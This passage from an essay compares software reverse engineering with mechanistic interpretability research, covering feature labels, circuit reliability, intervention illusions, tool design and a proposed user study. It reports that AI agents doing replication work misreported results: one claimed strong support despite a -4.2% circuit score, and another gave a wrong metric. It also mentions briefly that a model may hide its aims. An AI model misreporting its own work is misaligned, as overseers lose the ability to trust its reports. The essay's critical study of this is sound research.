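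Nanda came across this idea while studying a single neuron. He took the first 30 moves of a game, changed the last one, and copied activations from one version into the other to see which ones affected the network's score for a certain square. Copying one neuron's activation recovered 75% of the difference in that score. He looked at the 30 positions in which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on one square and a white disc diagonally next to it, and others had the colours the other way round. Once he relabelled the discs by whose turn it was, the pattern was consistent.

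Nanda trained a new probe without first checking the idea on many more neurons, and the probe worked. He and his colleagues could also change the network's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations along the directions they had found. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

The original probe results were correct for the property the researchers tested. A failed probe shows only that the network doesn't represent the chosen property in the form the probe tests for, and people naturally choose properties that make sense to a person looking at the board.

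### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when one of their models writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. They concluded that the model plans the rhyme in advance, but the case remains unresolved.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce this on smaller models that anyone can download. Interventions produced a curve of the same shape as the original, but no probe found the features for the planned word at the line break. The paper notes that reproducing the curve does not by itself show that the circuit has been reproduced.

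The conclusion also depended on how the researchers searched for features. When they looked for features whose effect resembled the target word, they mostly found ones involved in producing the word at that moment. When they traced which features had contributed to the output, they found ones that looked like planning. Someone who used only one method would have reached a simple answer, and the interventions wouldn't have shown that it depended on the search method, because the intervention procedure was the same in both cases.

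This doesn't refute the original claim about Anthropic's much larger model. Smaller models may not plan rhymes, or may do so in a form that the available tools miss. The original researchers also didn't report how strongly they changed the features or how likely each word was beforehand, so anyone repeating the work has to guess both. The paper proposes looking for the smallest model in which the whole result appears, including the features at the line break, which would be a better test than another matching curve.

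### How well do labels and circuits hold up?

A label that seems obvious can be wrong. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), machine-learning researchers from an online group read examples of text that activated different units, then rated how interpretable each unit was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features from a method like Ameisen and colleagues' averaged 52.8. Features from two circuits averaged 62.3 and 81.5.

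These scores show how clear the pattern seemed to the raters, not whether they had identified it correctly. The raters often labelled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". If the examples come from political articles, both labels fit, and reading more examples from the same articles would only make the wrong label look better. A researcher could distinguish the two by testing the feature on plural nouns from a recipe and singular nouns from a political speech.

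Circuits have a similar weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers can get a substantially different circuit for the same concept by swapping in equivalent examples or adding and removing a few. It also cites earlier work in which explanations fit the data used to find them but failed on other data. Two different circuits could both be right, since a network can contain several parts that do the same job, but researchers who present one of them as the mechanism claim more than their evidence supports.

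According to the full title of *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), evidence about circuits "Does Not Survive Defensible Analytic Variation", meaning that researchers who make different but reasonable analytic choices can reach different results from the same network. If so, a single successful intervention is weak support for a circuit unless it also succeeds under the other reasonable choices.

Sometimes a study's own evidence doesn't support its conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks interpretability projects by rerunning their code as well as reading their reports. In one project, an AI agent had tried to replicate a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit helps the model complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent concluded that the results strongly supported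 its account, although it reported the circuit's performance as −4.2%. A circuit that explained the behaviour should have accounted for much of the model's success, so a figure below zero is evidence against the agent's account.

In another replication by an agent, the report gave a score of 0.66 for how well the circuit matched the model, but all three reruns gave 0.72. The circuits overlapped, so the mistake may matter little there, but the reported number wasn't reliable. Human researchers may make such errors less often than the AI agents did, and two cases are too few to show how often anyone makes them.

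These findings would be hard to turn into a failure rate for published work because the researchers tested different kinds of claims. A circuit that changes with the examples has failed in a different way from a label that names the wrong pattern.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. They now prefer problems with a proxy task, a measurable test that stands in for the real goal. A wrong hypothesis should then produce a poor score, whether or not anyone has found the exact circuit.

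*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and describe the network more faithfully. Its main argument is that a task score can't separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be hiding its aims. The essay compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of relying on the messages a program prints.

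## Which findings about software analysts carry over to interpretability work?

Most findings about analysts depend on what binaries are like as well as on how people think. An analyst can make a good guess from an error message because a programmer wrote it, and can trust a debugger because it shows the program's actual memory. These findings therefore carry over to interpretability research only if neural networks provide similarly reliable evidence.

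### Clues: strings and activating examples

An analyst who finds the string "PIN too short" in a binary is reading words that a person chose, and can follow a cross-reference to the code that prints them. In interpretability work, the examples that activate a feature are a sample from whatever text the researcher searched, so searching a different text may produce a different clue.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT (2021)* describes such a case. When researchers read the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. They then tried 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, and the ones that activated the neuron most had nothing to do with song titles.

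*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a control test from the same work. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of top-activating sentences. They found one in 80% of the sets for 25 real units in BERT's final layer and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. They found one in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere. BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so even a random direction picks out sentences that resemble each other. The test covered one layer of an old model, but it means that a clear pattern in the examples is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

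The choice of examples affects how well a label predicts activation, even within one dataset. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model wrote labels for features, and the researchers tested how well each label predicted which texts would activate the feature. For one feature, a label written from only the texts that activated it most strongly scored 74%, while a label written from texts across all activation strengths scored 93%. For another feature, which responds to text about food, the first method scored 89% and the second scored 54%.

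Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that respond to a particular word, which are common in early layers, and features that make a particular word more likely as output, which are common in late layers. The second kind is the closest thing in a network to a string in a program, because its direct effect on the output can be computed from the network's fixed weights, without a sample of text. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label, so the analysts' habit of starting from clues probably works best in the early and late layers.

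### Cross-references and links between features

A cross-reference in a binary exists whatever input the program receives, but the links in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs hold for a single prompt. The original method also treated the model's attention as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs, but each graph still describes one prompt.

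Researchers can also calculate a weight between two features that is the same for every prompt. These weights seem more like cross-references, but millions of features share the same space inside the network, so nearly all of them have some connection, and a large weight may join two features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. An analyst would face the same problem if most cross-references led to code that never runs.

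The researchers reduced the problem by adjusting each weight V according to how often the two features are active together:

V′ = V × E[a₁a₂] / E[a₂]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the earlier and later feature, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together, the average of their product is zero and the link disappears. Many more of the remaining links made sense. But the adjusted value depends heavily on the sample, and some extremely small weights came out as strong links.

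Links from a graph are still useful for deciding what to test. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs predicted between pairs of features with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted and measured effects ranked the pairs identically.

To find links that don't depend on one wording, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) proposes combining results from several phrasings of the same fact and discarding any feature whose effect changes direction between them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) offers some reason to expect that stable links exist. The peripheral parts of its graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment varied from prompt to prompt, but the most important features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A researcher can treat these recurring features somewhat like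 a set of cross-references, but only after checking many prompts.

### Running code and changing activations

A researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, as an analyst can read memory in a debugger, and can change the prompt much as an analyst runs a program on a chosen input. Both tests carry over without difficulty because the network runs normally in both cases.

An intervention is more like patching a binary, which 5 of the 16 analysts interviewed by Votipka and colleagues did. An analyst who patches the PIN program to ignore the length check can see how the later code handles a three-character PIN, but in the original program that code would never receive one. The analyst knows this from reading the check. A researcher who changes an activation usually has no such way to tell whether the network could have reached that state by itself.

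*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often push a network outside its normal range. Ameisen and colleagues do this deliberately in their tests. To suppress a feature, they set its activation to the negative of its original value, which the feature could not otherwise reach because activations in their method are always zero or positive.

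The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later parts of the network. But it can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and this pathway may produce the output that the researcher predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrated such an illusion in two realistic settings. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the paper's definition would also reject explanations that most people would accept, and that its examples resulted from how the experimenters had trained and evaluated their method. The matter is hard to settle because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

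Interventions can also miss real effects. If a researcher switches off one component, another that is normally inactive may compensate, so the output barely changes and the first component looks unimportant.

Ameisen and colleagues' test of how a model adds 36 and 59 shows how easy it is to read too much into a result. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against taking the first result too literally, which they could do only because they ran the second test.

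### Comparison with a known implementation

The analyst who suspected Blowfish wanted to know what the code computed, so he could check by comparing its outputs with those of a published version. Interpretability researchers usually know what the network computes and want to know how. They can't learn this by comparing outputs, just as the tests in Burk and colleagues' contest couldn't detect that one team had used the wrong type of number.

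Addition is again a good example, because most people know an algorithm for it. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model gets correct answers by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths and combining them at the end, which is not the method children learn at school.

Researchers can compare mechanisms only in networks whose mechanism they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that researchers trained to carry out known algorithms. Eighty-five of the algorithms come from Tracr, a tool that turns a readable program into a transformer. The other is the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John.

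Researchers use these networks to test their methods, whereas the analyst used Blowfish to test a guess about a particular program. If a method recovers the known circuit, a researcher has more reason to trust it elsewhere, but how much more is unclear. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from Tracr networks may not hold for networks trained on ordinary data. InterpBench's networks should be somewhat better test cases, since they were trained, and circuit-finding methods behaved similarly on them and on natural networks.

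### Dismissing code at a glance

The faster analysts whom Mantovani and colleagues recorded dismissed about a fifth of the basic blocks in under two seconds. They could probably do this because compilers produce the same patterns in many programs, and programmers use the same libraries and handle errors in similar ways. The skill would carry over to interpretability only if parts of neural networks also recurred in recognisable forms.

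In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often parts recur within a network. They extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, first using large components and then individual neurons.

| | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Does removing a task's own circuit do more damage than removing another task's? | Hardly | Yes, far more |

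The large components recur, but mostly because the same ones appear in the circuits for all the tasks. One of the interviewed analysts avoided any function with a hundred callers, and a researcher might reasonably avoid these components too, since they reveal little about any one task. The neurons are specific to a task but change from example to example, so there is little for a researcher to learn to recognise.

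Li and Subramani also tried a second method of finding circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. So when a circuit looks familiar to a researcher, the resemblance may come from the method rather than the network.

The study compared examples and tasks within each model, so it can't show whether a pattern learned from one network helps with the next. Analysts find out that they dismissed the wrong block when the program doesn't do what they expect. Interpretability researchers rarely get such clear feedback, so experience may make them quicker but not more accurate.

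### The argument over whether networks resemble programs

Olah is the main advocate of transfer. He suggests asking a hard question about networks as if it were about ordinary programs, and thinks that many of the answers "plausibly transfer back". He isn't very worried about the size of networks, because people eventually understand large programs such as operating systems. But his argument depends on researchers being able to divide a network's activations into pieces that make sense separately. He thinks a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying".

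*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, argues that biologists don't despair of understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a network to the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule, and point out that no one has shown that AI reasoning consists of processes a person could grasp. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that an explanation short enough to remember could describe its behaviour. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task. Those parts explained less when the format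 of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons instead. The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering* expresses doubt that reverse engineering gets around the limits of human understanding any better than designing a system does.

The argument from size isn't convincing by itself, because analysts don't summarise whole programs either. They answer a particular question, such as whether a program leaks a password, and leave most of the code unread. But they can do this because programmers divided the work into functions and the disassembler shows which functions call which. If a network's parts interact much more freely, a researcher has less reason to think the unread part doesn't matter.

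Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more serious problem. They argue that any short explanation omits rare cases, which are often where the danger is. Vulnerability hunters look for exactly these cases. The analyst who examined `id_alloc` could rule out a flaw because he checked all four paths. Interpretability researchers can form and test guesses as analysts do, but they have no comparable list of paths through a network, so they can't yet reach the certainty that analysts sometimes get by checking every case.

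### What the five tool guidelines would mean

Votipka and colleagues ended their study with five guidelines for people who build reverse engineering tools. They note that nobody has yet tested whether following them helps. Each has a reasonable counterpart for interpretability tools:

| Guideline | Example for binaries | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the phases of the work | IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, which combine many analyses | One tool for surveying features, skimming them and testing them |
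| Show results in the code | Lighthouse, which highlights the blocks that a run reached | Results beside the words and components they concern |
| Join static and dynamic views | No complex example that the researchers knew of | Fixed weights beside the activations for a prompt |
| Let users choose methods | The Hex-Rays decompiler, which users can switch off to see the instructions | Several ways of finding a circuit, with their results side by side |
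| Support readability | DREAM++, a decompiler that gives variables meaningful names | Labels and groups that users can edit and mark as doubtful |

*circuit-tracer* already partly follows the first guideline, since it covers several steps of the work. But it starts from a prompt, so the researcher must already have chosen what to look at. The phases of interpretability work also differ from those of reverse engineering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a cycle of decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Software analysts don't need the first step because the disassembler splits a binary into functions and blocks. An interpretability tool would have to let users go back and divide the network differently when a part doesn't make sense.

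Showing results in context is harder for a network than for a program because a network has no readable code to attach them to. The philosophy students whom Lincroft and colleagues observed had trouble connecting the usual logit lens display to the model that produced it. The prompt is probably the best place to start attaching results, since users can read it.

Ameisen and colleagues' adjusted weights are an example of the third guideline, because they combine a fixed weight with activations from real text. A tool could show both the fixed and adjusted weights. If the fixed weight is large and the adjusted one is close to zero, the link probably never matters in practice.

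The fourth guideline needs more caution because it relies on users recognising when a method has failed, as did the analyst who blamed the decompiler for an impossible infinite loop. Interpretability researchers have less experience of how their methods fail, and letting them choose the method makes it easy to keep only the results that fit their hypothesis. The tool could reduce this risk by saving the results of every method they try.

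Researchers spend much of their manual effort on readability. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human work. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping and found that no single method was enough, and that human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones. Grouping can also hide problems. Their group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it deliberately because it was active on the prompt they were studying, but a later reader who saw only the group's label wouldn't know it was there.

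### A record for a tentative label

A name in a disassembler doesn't show why the analyst chose it or what else depends on it, and a feature label has the same weakness. Some AI systems that do interpretability research keep better records. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes one, HYVE. Before running a test, HYVE writes down a prediction and the results that would support or refute its hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE takes that into account when it proposes a new hypothesis. Another system, *Mechanist* (2026), keeps a list of established findings, unresolved questions and directions it hasn't explored.

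People could use a similar record. Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose 20 strongest examples all come from articles about music, and 18 contain a song title in quotation marks. "Song titles" is an obvious label, but "text in quotation marks" would fit the examples just as well. The researcher writes 50 sentences of each of four kinds and measures the feature's average activation:

| | With quotation marks | Without quotation marks |
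|---|---|---|
| Song title | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Speech | 7.6 | 0.2 |

If the feature responded to song titles, both numbers in the top row would be high and both in the bottom row low. Instead, the numbers depend almost entirely on the quotation marks. The researcher revises the record:

| Field | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Song titles | Text in quotation marks |
| Evidence | 18 of the 20 strongest examples, all from music articles | The four-way test above |
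| Prediction | High activation on song titles without quotation marks, low on quoted speech | High activation on quoted text in emails and news reports |
| Refuting result | Quoted speech activates the feature as strongly as song titles | Low activation on either source |
| Status | Refuted | Tentative, next test not yet run |
| Work that depends on the label | A group called "music" in one graph | The same group, marked for checking |

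Disassemblers have no equivalent of the last row. In the checksum example, nothing showed that `check_login` had depended on `hash_password`. Here, the researcher knows which group to reconsider.

The record covers only what activates the feature. A claim about what the network uses the feature for needs an intervention, such as suppressing the feature to see whether the model stops closing its quotations. If nothing changes, another component might have taken over, so the status field also needs an "inconclusive" option. HYVE makes only a yes-or-no decision after each test.

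Few people would fill in a form like this for every feature. The analysts Henry interviewed wrote down only enough to resume their work, and a busy researcher would probably do the same. A tool could fill in the examples and test results, leaving the researcher to write the label, the prediction and the refuting result.

### A study to test transfer

Researchers could test some of these comparisons by recording people as they work out what a network does. The study would need networks whose workings are already known, which InterpBench could supply.

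The participants might be 20 people with at least a year of interpretability research experience and 20 machine-learning students who have taken an introductory course. Classifying them in advance would avoid the circularity in Mantovani and colleagues' definition of experts. Each person would work on two small networks in a web tool that logs every component they open, prompt they try, intervention they make and label they assign. The tool should work without a helper in the room, since some of Lincroft and colleagues' students said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the facilitators.

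Each participant would first see misleading examples for one of the two networks and representative examples for the other. For instance, one Tracr program outputs the fraction of the letters so far that are an x. If every example begins with an x and contains no other x, the outputs are always 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and a participant could easily conclude that the network divides 1 by the position of each letter. Typing a sequence with two x's, or none, would refute this. Half of the participants would get the misleading examples with the first network and half with the second, so that the researchers could compare each participant across the two conditions.

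Every 15 minutes, the tool would ask participants what they think the network does, how sure they are from 0 to 100, and what result would change their mind. Together with the log, the answers would show:

- how long people keep a wrong belief after seeing an output that contradicts it
- whether their next experiment could have refuted what they believed
- whether the components they dismissed at a glance really play no part in the circuit

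The third measure tests whether quick dismissal carries over. It does if the experienced researchers dismiss more components than the students and are usually right. If they dismiss more but are often wrong, their confidence comes from something other than accurate judgment.

The 72 people in Mantovani and colleagues' study spent a total of 16,325 minutes on two small programs, or about 227 minutes each. At that rate, 40 people would need about 151 hours. Experts in the study averaged 92 minutes and novices 340, so the total could range from about 61 hours for 40 experts to 227 hours for 40 novices. The questions would add about 10 hours if each set took a minute. Votipka and colleagues paid $40 for interviews that averaged 70 minutes. At that rate, 151 hours would cost about $5,200, not counting the researchers' time. About a quarter of the people who responded to Mantovani and colleagues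 didn't finish, so the team would need to recruit around 53 people to end up with 40.

With 20 people in each group, researchers and students would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could detect a difference about half that size between misleading and representative examples, because all 40 people see both.

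Asking people what they believe may also make them more careful than usual. The team could leave the questions out for ten participants and compare how the two groups work, though a group that small would reveal only a big effect. The networks would also be tiny, with only a few dozen components, so the study couldn't show how well researchers choose which of a large language model's millions of features to look at.
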